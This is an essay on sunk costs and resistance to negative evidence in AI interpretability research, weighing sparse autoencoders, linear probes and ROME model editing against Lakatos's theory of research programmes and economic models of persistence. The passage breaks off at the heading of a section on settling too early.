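# Sunk costs, shared tooling and resistance to negative evidence in alignment research programmes

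## What sunk costs are and which alignment methods are at issue

A sunk cost is money, time or effort already spent that no present choice can recover. In textbook economics, sunk costs should not affect a decision, because they are the same whichever option is chosen. People often let them affect decisions anyway, which psychologists call the sunk cost effect. In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, Arkes and Blumer (1985) describe two friends with tickets to a football game during a blizzard. The one who won his ticket in a radio contest would rather stay at home, while the one who paid twelve dollars insists on going so as not to waste the money. Escalation of commitment is the usual name for putting still more into a failing course because of what one has already put in, or because one was responsible for starting it.

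Research groups have sunk costs too. In AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, several methods now have software libraries, trained components, public websites and people whose careers depend on them. Sometimes work on such a method continues after tests of it go badly. That might be the same mistake as in the football ticket example, or it might be good sense, and the two look the same from the outside.

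Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are networks that rewrite a language model's internal activity as a short list of hopefully meaningful parts. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported disappointing tests of SAEs in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2025). The team turned to other work and speculated that its field had somewhat over-invested in SAEs. Nine months later, the company released *Gemma Scope 2* (Google DeepMind, 2025), a set of SAEs and related tools for every size of its Gemma 3 models. Making it meant storing about 110 petabytes of data and training over a trillion parameters. This spending was new, so it was not yet a sunk cost in March.

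The new release is not obviously a case of escalation. Smith and colleagues had said in March that SAEs were worth keeping in the toolkit, and had named a new training method, the Matryoshka technique, as a hopeful sign. Google DeepMind used that technique in the release. The papers that followed in 2026 are not obviously a sign of stubbornness either. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) offers a new variety of SAE, but *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares SAEs with random baselines, and *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) examines the benchmarks used to evaluate them. A count of papers on a method therefore includes papers that criticise it. In October 2026, *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) was still examining whether the parts an SAE finds are reproducible.

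Researchers are resisting evidence if they would continue their work whatever the tests showed, or if past investment explains why they continue better than anything they expect to gain. Continuing is reasonable if they can say what they expect to improve and what result would make them stop.

### The methods

The cases come from interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside a neural network. A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), which pass through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for each token. The model computes these activations using its weights, which are numbers set during training.

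A linear probe is the simplest tool here. To test whether a model's activations carry information about whether a user's request is harmful, a researcher collects activations from requests already labelled harmful or harmless. She then fits a classifier that compares a weighted sum of the activation values with a threshold. If the classifier sorts new requests correctly, the activations carry that information. Probes take little compute, but they find only what someone has chosen to label. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that probes also pick up correlations, so they can detect information that the model never uses.

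A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. Behind it stands the superposition hypothesis, on which a model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions. Each concept is a direction in the space of activations, and the crowding does little harm because few concepts are active at once. To separate them, researchers train a small two-layer network on the model's activations. An encoder turns an activation vector *h* into a much longer vector *z*, and a decoder turns *z* back into an approximation *ĥ*. In a common version, training minimises

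‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ · (total activity in *z*),

where λ sets the price of activity, so the network has to rebuild *h* from a few active entries. Each entry is a latent with its own direction in the decoder, and the full set of directions is the dictionary. People, or another language model, then read the texts on which a latent is active and write a description of it. All this assumes that concepts are directions and that sparse descriptions are the intelligible ones. It is also expensive. Each layer under study needs its own SAE, which Sharkey and colleagues note typically has more parameters than the layer itself. Nor is there an answer key, since nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to mark a dictionary against.

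Causal tracing is a method for finding where a model recalls a fact. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, ran a model three times on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the clean run, the model answers "Seattle", and they saved every activation. In the corrupted run, they added random noise to the tokens that name the Space Needle, which usually stops the model from answering correctly. In the last run, they kept the noise but restored the clean activation at a single token and layer. The probability of "Seattle" in that run, minus its probability in the corrupted run, is the indirect effect of the restored activation. They repeated this across tokens and layers. Averaged over 1,000 facts, the indirect effect had a peak in the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name, and most of that effect came from the feed-forward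 modules, the parts of a layer that process each token separately.

Model editing means changing a model's weights so that it gives a new answer about a particular fact. Meng and colleagues built an editor, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), on the strength of their map. They treated one weight matrix *W* in a middle layer as a lookup table, where a key vector for the subject retrieves a value vector for what the model has learned about it. To move the Space Needle to Paris, they average the activations that its name produces in various contexts to get a key *k*\*, and search for a value *v*\* that makes the model answer "Paris". Then they replace *W* with

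*Ŵ* = *W* + Λ(*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ,

where *C* summarises the keys that ordinary text produces and Λ is proportional to the gap between *v*\* and what *W* returned before. The result satisfies *Ŵk*\* = *v*\* and disturbs the other entries as little as possible. A good edit survives a rewording of the question and leaves other landmarks where they were. Nothing in the algebra requires a middle layer. The reason for editing there was the tracing map, and later experiments undid the connection between where tracing points and where editing works.

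### Sunk costs and the reasons that resemble them

Suppose a researcher has spent six months training a dictionary and must now build a detector for harmful requests. The job will take four more weeks with the dictionary. A linear probe would work equally well and take three weeks, including one to learn the tools, so she should switch. If the tools took three weeks to learn, the probe would take five weeks in total and she should stay with the dictionary. The six months are irrelevant to both comparisons. If she stays with the dictionary because otherwise those months will have been for nothing, she is making the same mistake as the football fan.

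The week of learning is a switching cost, meaning the time a researcher would still have to spend to move to another method. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, traces such costs to investments specific to one supplier that a buyer must repeat for the next, and gives learning a new software package as an example. People confuse switching costs with sunk costs because the same months produce both. The time already spent mastering SAE software can't be recovered, but a researcher deciding whether to switch should count the actual time needed to learn other software, which may be quite small for a linear probe.

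She might also keep the dictionary for a different job. Smith and colleagues used theirs to find formatting differences between the harmful and harmless examples in their own data that a classifier could have exploited. A tool that was outperformed at one task can still be useful for another, and continuing to use it is not evidence of irrationality.

Some people also believe that dictionaries will improve, which is a reason to research them but a weak reason to build a detector from one now. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) rightly make a similar distinction in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*. They wrote that working towards a more ambitious future SAE can be reasonable, provided nobody mistakes this for a belief that present ones are great. Being too optimistic about future dictionaries is a mistake about dictionaries, which is different from honouring a sunk cost.

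All this fits in one inequality. Let *V* be what she can expect from continuing, counted from today, *V*′ what she can expect from the alternative, and *S* the switching cost. She should move when

*V*′ − *S* > *V*.

Past spending has no term of its own, but it can still matter by changing one of the others. *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* (McAfee, Mialon and Mialon, 2010) lists information, reputation and limits on money or time as ways this happens. *Mnemonomics* (Baliga and Ely) works out a case involving information, in which a person who has forgotten why she began a project can take how much she spent as evidence that the prospects once looked good.

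Past spending can also inflate *V* without supplying any information. Arkes and Blumer found that people asked to imagine having already invested in a project rated its chances higher than people who had invested nothing. So a sincere forecast that SAEs will get better may still be a result of sunk costs, and asking the forecaster will not reveal this. One remedy is to tie the forecast to a proxy task, an objective task on today's models that measures progress toward a goal nobody can test yet. Proxy tasks are central to the change of direction that Nanda, the head of the DeepMind team, describes in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

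*The Sunk Cost "Fallacy" Is Not a Fallacy* (Doody, 2020) gives a cleaner test for a single decision. You honour sunk costs if you choose one option but, all else the same, would have chosen the other had you not made the earlier investment. Suppose a colleague had given the researcher the identical dictionary, and she understood it just as well. If she would then use the probe, but in fact uses the dictionary, she is choosing it because of the six months she spent. Her skill with dictionaries must be the same in both cases, or the test will count a switching cost as a sunk cost.

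### How past investment could keep a line going

Nobody can run that test on a whole field, so the evidence has to come from patterns in who continues and when. Past investment could produce such patterns in at least four ways.

The most visible is shared tooling, meaning the libraries, trained artefacts, benchmarks and demonstration sites that many groups use for one method. Meng and colleagues put their code, data and an interactive notebook online with their paper. For SAEs, the public site Neuronpedia has a page on *Gemma-3-12B* where visitors can look up individual latents from Gemma Scope 2 and find tools for steering models, evaluating SAEs and exporting data. Kantamneni and colleagues could get similar results with simpler methods when they looked for flaws in datasets, but found the work considerably easier with infrastructure like this. If tooling is what keeps people on a method,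 they should use the method more where tools are available. Newcomers with nothing invested would take up SAEs about as readily as veterans, and everyone would use them more on models with released dictionaries than on similar models without them. People would then be choosing SAEs because they are easy to use, which is mostly rational, at least for each group taken singly. Neuronpedia now also hosts tools for other methods, which should give people less reason to stay with any one of them.

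Concern for personal reputation would produce a different pattern. Kanodia and colleagues (1989) show that a manager whose ability others can judge only from his actions and their results may persist with a bad project to hide what dropping it would reveal. Doody makes a related point with a ticket clerk who mistakenly hands a customer an opera ticket in place of a $100 bill. The customer is out $100, just like someone who bought the ticket, but feels little pressure to go because he never chose it. So people who invented or championed a method should hold on to it longer than equally skilled people who inherited it or were assigned it, and the gap should narrow where nobody is watching.

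Team identity can bias even people who have no papers of their own at stake, through identity-protective reasoning, which means judging evidence by whether it threatens one's standing in a group. One could test for this by giving members of rival camps the same experiment with the winning method's name swapped and checking whether their opinion of the methodology changes too. People at least joke about such camps. *Methodological disaster zone* (2026) recounts that after other researchers published a rebuttal of a benchmark paper on SAEs by two Stanford researchers, the pair's adviser posted a rap with one verse against SAEs and one against causal interpretability. The rap is only weak evidence that anyone's judgement is biased.

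The last route is funding for research positions. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) include a project on a new kind of SAE from the company's fellowship programme, so such work was still funded in June 2026. If funding holds people in place, we would expect them to change direction when grants and fellowships end rather than when bad results arrive. Fellows do not always follow this pattern. Kantamneni and Engels tested SAEs during MATS, a programme that pairs junior researchers with mentors. They admit in their post that "we really wanted SAEs to win!", but they published the negative result anyway.

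A correlation between investment and persistence would be weak evidence of a sunk cost effect, because people who pay more for something usually value it more and would use it more anyway (Guenzel 2020). The researchers who invested most in SAEs presumably had the highest hopes for them. To avoid this problem, Guenzel studies company takeovers in which chance changes the cost after the parties have signed, and tests whether buyers who happened to pay more are slower to sell. An equivalent test in alignment would compare two groups with the same dictionary and the same expectations, one of which paid twice as much because a training run crashed.

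### Three kinds of negative evidence

How much persistence is reasonable also depends on what went wrong. The mildest case is a failed application, where the method did not do a particular job, perhaps because the job was a bad fit. Smith and colleagues admitted that they had started with SAEs and looked for problems to use them on, and that one failure or success changes the overall estimate of the method only a little. A run of failures is stronger evidence. They argued that good uses should not be so hard to find if the method were as good as its supporters hoped.

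A loss to a baseline means that a simpler or random method did as well or better, so the method being tested may have worked and still been unnecessary. Researchers disagree about whom such a loss should discourage. In the discussion under the DeepMind post, Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, argued that when an obvious baseline from outside interpretability wins, it nearly always shows that interpretability as a whole is less needed than people thought. He counted linear probes used purely as classifiers among such baselines, and thought even a perfect SAE might not yield better detectors than an ordinary probe. The DeepMind side replied that people care about detecting harmful intent, so if probes manage it where SAEs do not, that counts against SAEs. Both can be right, because Marks is talking about whether SAEs find real structure in a model and the reply is about whether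 they are worth investing in.

A refuted assumption does more damage, because it removes the reason for expecting the method to work. SAEs would lose that reason if the concepts that matter turned out not to be directions, or if sparse descriptions turned out to be no more intelligible than dense ones. ROME would lose it if tracing turned out not to show where to edit. The method may still be useful, though. A model-editing method can still make edits after its rationale has been refuted, and Sharkey and colleagues allow that confused concepts can be useful in practice. A refutation can also be hard to recognise, since the same bad result may reflect a false premise or a badly trained SAE. Smith and colleagues thought it extremely hard to tell fundamental flaws from fixable ones. Supporters of a method can therefore nearly always blame something fixable, and the philosopher Imre Lakatos tried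 to say when they have done so too often.

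## Lakatos on when a research programme is degenerating

Imre Lakatos (1922–1974) was a Hungarian philosopher who fled to Britain in 1956 and joined Karl Popper's department at the London School of Economics. Popper held that honest scientists should say in advance what result would make them give up their theory, and give it up if they get that result. Lakatos thought that good scientists had never behaved like this. In *The methodology of scientific research programmes* (1978), he points out that when Newton published his theory of gravitation, everyone knew that it could not properly explain the motion of the moon. Under Popper's rule, astronomers would have had to drop the best theory they had. But letting scientists keep a theory after a failed test would also let cranks keep theirs, so Lakatos wanted a standard that would distinguish the two.

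Lakatos judged research programmes rather than individual theories. A research programme is a series of theories that share a hard core and a way of working. The hard core is the set of assumptions that the programme's members have decided not to give up. For Newtonians, these were the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. A protective belt surrounds the core, made up of auxiliary assumptions about such things as the masses of the planets and how the atmosphere bends light. When a prediction fails, members change the belt and leave the core alone, a rule Lakatos calls the negative heuristic. The positive heuristic is a rough plan for how to develop the belt and in what order.

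Lakatos illustrates the plan with Newton's research. Newton began with one point-like planet orbiting a fixed, point-like sun. His third law ruled this out, because the planet must pull on the sun too, so he let both bodies revolve around their common centre of gravity. Then he added more planets, gave them size, set them spinning and let them pull on one another. He didn't worry about the data until that stage. He knew the early versions were false and knew roughly what would replace them, so an observation that refuted one of them would have taught him nothing.

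SAE research fits this scheme reasonably well. Its core is the assumption that concepts are directions and that sparse descriptions are the intelligible ones. The belt includes the dictionary size, the sparsity penalty, the choice of layer, the training text and how people label latents. Lakatos would not object if a group that failed a test changed any of these and tried again, but he would ask what else the change predicts.

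### The test

Lakatos assesses a series of theories, each of which alters the belt of the one before to deal with some failure and keeps whatever its predecessor got right. He calls the series theoretically progressive if every new theory predicts some novel, unexpected fact, and empirically progressive if observation also confirms some of those predictions. A programme that meets both conditions is progressive, and one that does not is degenerating. He then relaxes the second condition so that confirmations need only come now and then, though every change must still predict something new. A programme can therefore be progressive despite a long run of wrong predictions if it eventually gets some right, but not if it goes through a run of changes that predict nothing new.

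The discovery of Neptune is the standard example of a good rescue. In the 1840s, Uranus was straying from its calculated path. Urbain Le Verrier kept Newton's laws and changed the protective belt by supposing that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. He predicted where the planet would be, and in 1846 Johann Galle found Neptune within about a degree of that position. Le Verrier later tried to explain a drift in Mercury's orbit the same way, by proposing another planet closer to the sun. That was also a new prediction, but nobody ever found the planet.

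In the last years of Niels Bohr's early theory of the atom, its formula for the light that two-atom molecules emit disagreed with the measurements. Bohr's followers replaced the term *m*² with *m*(*m* + 1), which fitted. They had no independent reason for the change, and it predicted nothing beyond the measurements they had chosen it to fit. Lakatos counts this as a symptom of degeneration, even though he adds that wave mechanics, the theory that replaced Bohr's, showed why such patches were correct.

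Lakatos noticed a loophole in the requirement that a theory predict something new. Anyone can meet it by adding an unrelated but testable claim to the theory. He closed the loophole by requiring a closer connection than mere conjunction, and conceded that this involves a judgement about simplicity. People who build tools can use the same trick. A detector that combines an SAE with a linear probe might beat every competitor entirely because of the probe.

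Whether a programme is degenerating also depends on which facts count as new. At first, Lakatos counted only facts that nobody knew yet, so Einstein oddly got no credit for explaining the drift in Mercury's orbit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), he later accepted an amendment from his co-author Elie Zahar, under which a known fact also counts if no rival predicts it and nobody devised the programme's core to explain it. Machine-learning researchers follow a similar rule when they test a model on data kept out of its training.

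Lakatos held that a theory's scientific value has nothing to do with how firmly people believe it. His test therefore does not address motives and cannot show that sunk costs keep a programme going. It can show whether people's persistence needs explaining, since they have an obvious reason to stay with a progressive programme. If the programme is degenerating, they may be honouring a sunk cost, but they may also face a high switching cost or expect the programme to recover.

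### Why one failed test settles so little

The hard core of a programme usually predicts nothing by itself. Newton's laws do not say what anyone will see in the night sky until an astronomer adds assumptions about where the planets are and how heavy they are. The logic of a failed test is therefore:

If (core and belt), then *O*. Not *O*. Therefore, not (core and belt).

Something in the brackets is false, but the test does not show which part. Philosophers call this the Duhem problem, after the French physicist Pierre Duhem.

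Lakatos imagines an astronomer whose planet strays from its Newtonian path. The astronomer proposes a second planet, too small for existing telescopes to see, and gets a grant to build a bigger one. The new telescope finds nothing, so he proposes that a cloud of cosmic dust is hiding the planet, and gets a satellite to look for it. The satellite finds no cloud, so he proposes that a magnetic field disturbed its instruments. Another satellite finds no field. He never blames Newton. This version reads like a satire on stubbornness, and about thirty pages later Lakatos cites the same story as an example of progress, with every prediction coming true in the end. The astronomer could not have known which version he was in until the end.

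A team whose SAE fails to detect harmful intent is in a similar position. If the team says only that the dictionary was perhaps too small, it has made the same kind of patch as Bohr's followers. If it predicts that a dictionary twice the size will contain a latent for harmful intent, and that this latent will also be active on harmful requests in languages nobody has tried, it has done what Le Verrier did. The prediction may fail, but other people can check it.

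Lakatos was especially lenient towards young programmes. He thought it "dangerous methodological cruelty" to hold a first version to a strict test, since the first novel facts may take decades of theoretical work. His example is the kinetic theory, which explains heat as the motion of molecules. Until 1905, when it yielded an account of Brownian motion (the jiggling of tiny particles in a fluid), it seemed to lag behind a rival that described heat without molecules. He says a new programme should be sheltered "for a while", provided it would count as progressive without its powerful rival, but he doesn't specify how long. Decades would be far too generous for interpretability, where a group can train a dictionary and test it within weeks, so the number of fair chances a programme has had is a better guide than its age to how long to shelter it.

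A programme that loses to a rival can also return with a new version that makes a further prediction and turns out to be right. This is why Lakatos denies that any experiment refutes a programme immediately. Thomas Young claimed in 1802 that his double-slit experiment decided between the wave and particle theories of light, but other physicists agreed only after Augustin Fresnel had developed the wave theory much further. For Lakatos, the objective reason to eliminate a programme is a rival that explains its successes and predicts more. It is less clear whether he thought people should stay with a degenerating programme when there is no such rival. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he seems to have thought it reasonable to give up Marxism without another theory of capitalism's fate to replace it.

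A degenerating programme can sometimes recover by changing its plan without changing its core. Kitajima (2025), in *Bell Meets General Philosophers of Science*, applies this idea to superdeterminism, the view that hidden causes in the distant past also fix which measurements physicists make. Kitajima thinks superdeterminism currently does worse than its main competitor by Lakatos's standards, but that weaker versions might become progressive.

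An embarrassment to his own school later showed that Lakatos had good reason to be cautious about final verdicts. In 1974, with Lakatos's active help, Peter Urbach argued that the programme explaining group differences in IQ scores by environment was degenerating compared with the one explaining them by heredity. Thirteen years later, James Flynn reported massive gains in scores from one generation to the next, which heredity could not explain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this put the environmental programme in the lead.

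### Feyerabend's objection

The philosopher Paul Feyerabend, a close friend of Lakatos, thought this leniency made the standard empty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out his dilemma. If scientists must leave degenerating programmes and funders must stop paying for them, the rule will end some programmes that would have recovered, which is the fault Lakatos found in Popper. If scientists may stay as long as they like, the standard forbids nothing, and Feyerabend compared it to a state whose police may call people criminals but may never arrest anyone. Such a standard is hard to distinguish from his own slogan, "anything goes".

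Lakatos replied that he was appraising research programmes, not telling scientists what to do about them. He thought scientists could persist with a degenerating programme provided they admitted its failures and kept the record public. He was harsher in his 1971 essay "History of Science and Its Rational Reconstructions", where he said that people who stick to such a programme can mostly do so only in private, because journal editors should refuse their papers and research foundations should refuse to fund them.

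The first part of the reply is better than Feyerabend allowed, because a duty to admit the score forbids a group from reporting only its wins, dropping a benchmark after losing on it, or presenting a patch as if it had been a prediction. An appraisal can also be useful without compelling anyone, just as lenders want to see a credit rating even though it forbids no loans.

Lakatos expects defenders of a programme to admit its record of successes and failures, but his own example suggests that people may not be able to agree on that record at the time. Bohr's theory implied a formula for the colours of light from hydrogen that Johann Balmer had already found by fitting the data. Lakatos argues that this result came to count as a novel fact only after Bohr's programme had proved itself in other ways. If novelty can take years to recognise, defenders of a failing programme can sincerely say that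 theirs has not been recognised yet. A group can avoid much of this problem by writing down, before the experiment, what it expects and what would count as a failure.

The harsher part of the reply brings back the first half of the dilemma, because an appraisal that editors and foundations act on works as advice, whatever the philosopher calls it. A foundation that applied the rule strictly in 1900 might have cut off the kinetic theory five years too early. Researchers who lose support would also struggle to continue in private if their work needs expensive computing. A funder could reduce its support without ending it, or pay for one more attempt with a stated goal, but it could not use Lakatos's criteria to decide how much to pay or for how long. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds no worked-out answer in his letters to Feyerabend and calls the matter an open problem.

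Feyerabend is right that Lakatos's criteria don't give a stopping date. This is a smaller problem than it sounds, because the decision to stop depends on more than the programme's record. In the inequality *V*′ − *S* > *V*, a degenerating record is a reason to lower *V*, the value expected from continuing. How far to lower it depends on how likely the programme is to recover and how valuable a recovery would be. A group that wants a stopping date has to set one by other means, such as a budget or deadline fixed in advance.

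In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), Larry Laudan distinguished accepting a theory from pursuing it. To accept a theory is to treat it as if it were true, and the best candidate is the one whose tradition has solved the most important problems so far. To pursue a theory is to work on it, which can be reasonable even if its overall record is weaker than its rivals', provided it is currently progressing faster. Lakatos had conflated the two by defining the rejection of a programme as the decision to stop working on it. Under Laudan's distinction, a safety team can decline to rely on SAEs in a deployed monitor while a research team keeps trying to improve them. However, a line of research that has a weaker record than its rivals and is also progressing more slowly meets neither standard.

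Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, would look for a crisis, a period in which a community loses confidence in its shared way of working. Until then, scientists treat failures as puzzles and blame the researcher before the tools. A serious problem can last a long time without causing a crisis. *Notes on Crowther and the "Interpretation" of Quantum Mechanics* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2025) applies this to the measurement problem. That problem is the question of how a quantum measurement comes to have a single outcome, and it does not disrupt physicists' daily work. The absence of a crisis among a method's users is therefore weak evidence that its foundations are sound, especially if its software works well.

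### When the product is a tool

Lakatos wrote mainly about theories, whereas an SAE is a tool. He came closest to this case in judging Rudolf Carnap, who was trying to build a logic of confirmation and made no empirical predictions. Carnap began by asking how facts can partly confirm scientific theories and ended up, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, with technical papers about drawing coloured balls out of an urn. Each problem had led to smaller ones, and because he solved some of these, the work looked busy and successful to its supporters. Lakatos did not mind if researchers solved a different problem from the one they began with, as long as the new problem was more interesting. He called a programme degenerating when they solved less interesting problems or, in the extreme case, "no other problems but those which one has oneself created".

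Tool-building is prone to degeneration. A dictionary that rebuilds activations more accurately from fewer active latents is a better dictionary, but it may not let anyone do anything new with a language model. Lakatos's two conditions therefore need adapting to tools. Theoretical progress requires the makers of each new version to name a task, outside the tool's own measures, at which they expect it to beat the best simple method. Empirical progress requires new versions to sometimes do so. The programme is degenerating if new versions improve only on the tool's own measures, or if the makers change the list of tasks every time the tool loses to a simple method.

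Beating a baseline plays the same part for a tool as predicting a novel fact does for a theory. Lakatos gave no credit for a prediction that a rival made equally well, and a tool's rival is whatever easier method would do the job. A method can succeed in one of these ways and fail in the other. ROME still edits facts, although causal tracing failed to predict where editing succeeds. SAEs have a poor record against linear probes as detectors, but that leaves open whether they can find things that nobody thought to label. If an SAE's dictionary revealed something unexpected about a model, and an independent experiment confirmed it, that would be a novel fact in Lakatos's original sense. Even then, someone might have found it as quickly by reading the model's outputs.

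Lakatos's condition for replacing a programme is harder to adapt. He requires a new theory to explain everything the old one got right. By analogy, a linear probe could never replace a dictionary, because people also use dictionaries to steer models and search datasets. Supporters of a general-purpose tool can always name another job at which nobody has beaten it yet. It seems fairer to compare methods job by job and treat all the simple methods as a single rival. If, for each job people care about, some simple method beats the general-purpose tool, it is a poor defence of the tool that no single method wins at all of them.

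There has also been an attempt to put a number on degeneration. Pollanen (2026), in *The Certainty Bound*, considers fields in which each round of studies builds on the significant findings of the last. Let *π*ₓ be the chance that a follow-up hypothesis is true, given that the finding behind it is true. Let *Λ* be the probability of a significant result when a hypothesis is true, divided by its probability when the hypothesis is false. Pollanen calls a programme degenerative if

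*π*ₓ*Λ* ≤ 1,

because each round of findings will then be less reliable than the last. When true findings are already rare, each round multiplies their share by roughly *π*ₓ*Λ*. For early studies that tested hand-picked genes for links to traits, Pollanen uses *π*ₓ = 0.10 and *Λ* = 7, which gives 0.7. The share of significant findings that are true then falls from 12.5% to 3.7% over three rounds of follow-up.

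The threshold's accuracy depends on these inputs, which nobody can observe directly. Elsewhere in the preprint, Pollanen gives the same kind of study a *Λ* of 10, which would put the ratio at exactly 1. The model also assumes that every study's result is either significant or not significant, whereas interpretability papers mostly report scores. Pollanen concedes that the ratio measures only reliability and leaves out theoretical stagnation and the adjustment of assumptions after the fact. Lakatos cared most about those two faults. A group that published only true findings about problems its own tool had created would easily pass Pollanen's test.

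## Formal models of when continuing is rational

Lakatos left open how long researchers should persist with a method whose record is poor. Economists and philosophers of science have modelled that decision mathematically. In several of their models, people who reason correctly about their own interests persist despite the poor record.

### Reputation

*Escalation Errors and the Sunk Cost Effect* (Kanodia, Bushman and Dickhaut, 1989) describes a manager who has to choose between two projects. Which is better depends on a fact that a talented manager is more likely to know at the start. A manager who does not know it picks a project at random and learns the fact partway through. If he picked wrongly, his project earnings would be higher if he switched, even after the cost of switching. Future employers see only which projects he ran and how they turned out, not what he knew or when, and they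 pay more for a manager who seems talented.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of all managers are talented, and that 80% of talented managers and 40% of the others know the fact at the start. Only managers who learn the fact late switch, so employers should put the chance that a manager who switches is talented at 25%. If every manager who picked wrongly switches, employers should put the chance at about 56% for a manager who stays, ignoring what they learn from the project's results. Switching therefore lowers employers' estimate by about 31 percentage points compared with staying. A manager will stay with the wrong project if the lower estimate would reduce his future pay by more than he gains by switching.

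The penalty depends on what other managers do. If nobody switches, staying is no sign of talent, and the gap shrinks to 25 points. Kanodia and colleagues prove that managers who picked wrongly all switch if the gain from switching is large enough, never switch if it is small enough, and switch some of the time if it is in between. The problem disappears if employers can see what the manager knew and when. It also shrinks if they are already nearly certain how good he is, because more evidence will hardly change their minds.

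They also sketch a version with more stages, in which learning the bad news later reflects worse on the manager. He then switches if the news comes early and persists if it comes late, when he has also spent more. An observer would see persistence rise with past spending and might conclude that the manager was honouring sunk costs, when he was only protecting his reputation.

A related model, in *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers* (Prendergast and Stole, 1996), describes a manager who wants to look like a fast learner. Early in his career he exaggerates his own information, and later he becomes unwilling to change his investments when new information arrives. If researchers behave like this, veterans will be slower than newcomers to leave a method, regardless of how much they have put into it.

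These models only partly fit interpretability research. A group that trains dictionaries has private information about its failed runs, as the first model requires. But once another group publishes an unfavourable comparison with a simple baseline, the bad news is public and continuing hides much less. The model also assumes that changing direction looks bad, but researchers who publish their own negative results may well gain respect for it. Berg, Dickhaut and Kanodia (2009), in *The Role of Information Asymmetry in Escalation Phenomena*, report experiments in which unequal information played a key role in when people escalated. They add that organisations can change who knows what, for example by having someone outside the project see the results as they come in.

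People who persist to protect their reputations will seldom admit it while the admission could still hurt them. Kanodia and colleagues therefore expect documented cases to come from people who admit it anonymously or long afterwards.

### The option to stop later

A project that will probably fail can still be worth starting, or continuing, if the people running it can stop partway. Suppose a project costs 10 and has a one in four chance of paying 30. Anyone who has to commit the full 10 at the outset loses 2.5 on average. Now suppose the first 2 pays for a pilot that shows for certain whether the project will work. Three times out of four, the researchers stop after losing 2. The fourth time, they spend the remaining 8 and collect 30. Their average gain is

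0.25 × (30 − 8) − 2 = 3.5.

The improvement of 6 is the option value, which is the value of deciding after learning more. The team gains it only if it is willing to stop. A team that would spend the remaining 8 regardless of the pilot's results is back to losing 2.5.

The standard model for repeated choices is the multi-armed bandit, which *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026) describes as the canonical model of when to exploit a known option and when to explore an uncertain one. A gambler faces several slot machines and can learn how often one pays only by playing it. Suppose she believes the first machine pays 25% of the time and the second 75%, when the true figures are 80% and 75%. If she always plays the machine that looks better, she will keep playing the second, which will pay about as often as she expects, and she will never learn that the first pays more often. She should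 sometimes play the machine that looks worse, especially if she has many plays left.

Exploration is most useful where people know least, and after several tests of an established method, they often know less about its rival. The value of exploration is therefore a weaker defence of the established method than it may seem. Some defenders might say instead that the field should keep using a method in case it is needed later. They have a point if the only people who know how to use it would otherwise leave and forget. If the code and the trained dictionaries will still be online, a group can stop now and resume later fairly easily.

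### Dividing the work

A field can also gain when people who agree about the evidence work on different methods. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines a community of chemists trying to find the structure of a molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography, or guess and build models. Everyone agrees that crystallography is more likely to succeed, so every chemist uses it, and they never find the answer because only guessing and building models would have worked.

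To work out how many people should use each method, Kitcher supposes that method *i* succeeds with probability

*pᵢ*(1 − e^(−*kn*))

if *n* people work on it. Here *pᵢ* is the most that any amount of effort could achieve, and *k* measures how quickly extra people help. He assumes for simplicity that the methods cannot both succeed. If there are *N* people in all and method 1 is the more promising, the best number to put on it is

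*n* = (*kN* + ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂) / 2*k*.

The field should split whenever ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂ is less than *kN*. That is more likely if there are many people, if extra people help quickly, or if the two methods are about equally promising.

With twenty researchers, *k* = 0.1 and ceilings of 0.6 and 0.3, the chance of success is 52% if everyone uses the better method and 59% if seven of them use the worse one. But those seven would be working on a method they think is less likely to succeed, and a researcher who only wants to back the likelier method will not volunteer.

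Kitcher points out that less noble motives can help. Suppose that whoever finds the answer wins a prize, and that everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win it. A crowded method is then less attractive, because more people compete for the same prize. In the example, eighteen people would use the better method and two the worse one, for a 56% chance of success. Michael Strevens, in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), similarly explains why scientists give all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. He treats this priority rule as a way to allocate resources among research programmes to society's benefit.

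Kitcher includes perseverance and "personal investment" among the other motives that might bring a field closer to the best division of labour. So a researcher who honours a sunk cost could be making a mistake that benefits her field. His examples are Joseph Priestley, who kept defending the phlogiston theory of burning after almost every other chemist had dropped it, and Alexander du Toit, who developed the theory of continental drift when geophysicists thought they had shown it to be impossible. Only du Toit's side eventually won, but Kitcher thinks both sciences were better off because somebody tried.

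Kitcher's argument only supports keeping a minority on the weaker method, though, so it can't justify a field where most people still use it. The right size for that minority also shrinks as bad results come in. If the weaker method's ceiling fell from 0.3 to 0.15, three of the twenty researchers should stay with it, and if it fell below 0.08, none should.

Prizes can also fail when a method gives almost no return until several people work on it, because nobody gains by moving first and a large field can get stuck. Kitcher's solution is a laboratory director who can move a whole group at once. His model also assumes that prize-seekers know how likely each method is to succeed with a given number of people, which he defends as an idealisation of the rough judgements scientists already make. Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon criticised both Kitcher's and Strevens's models, in a project described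 on Weisberg's web page *Division of Cognitive Labor*. When they relaxed the models' assumptions in simulations, the results did not hold up. The case for having some people on the method less likely to succeed survives this criticism better than the claim that ambition will put the right number there.

### Settling too early

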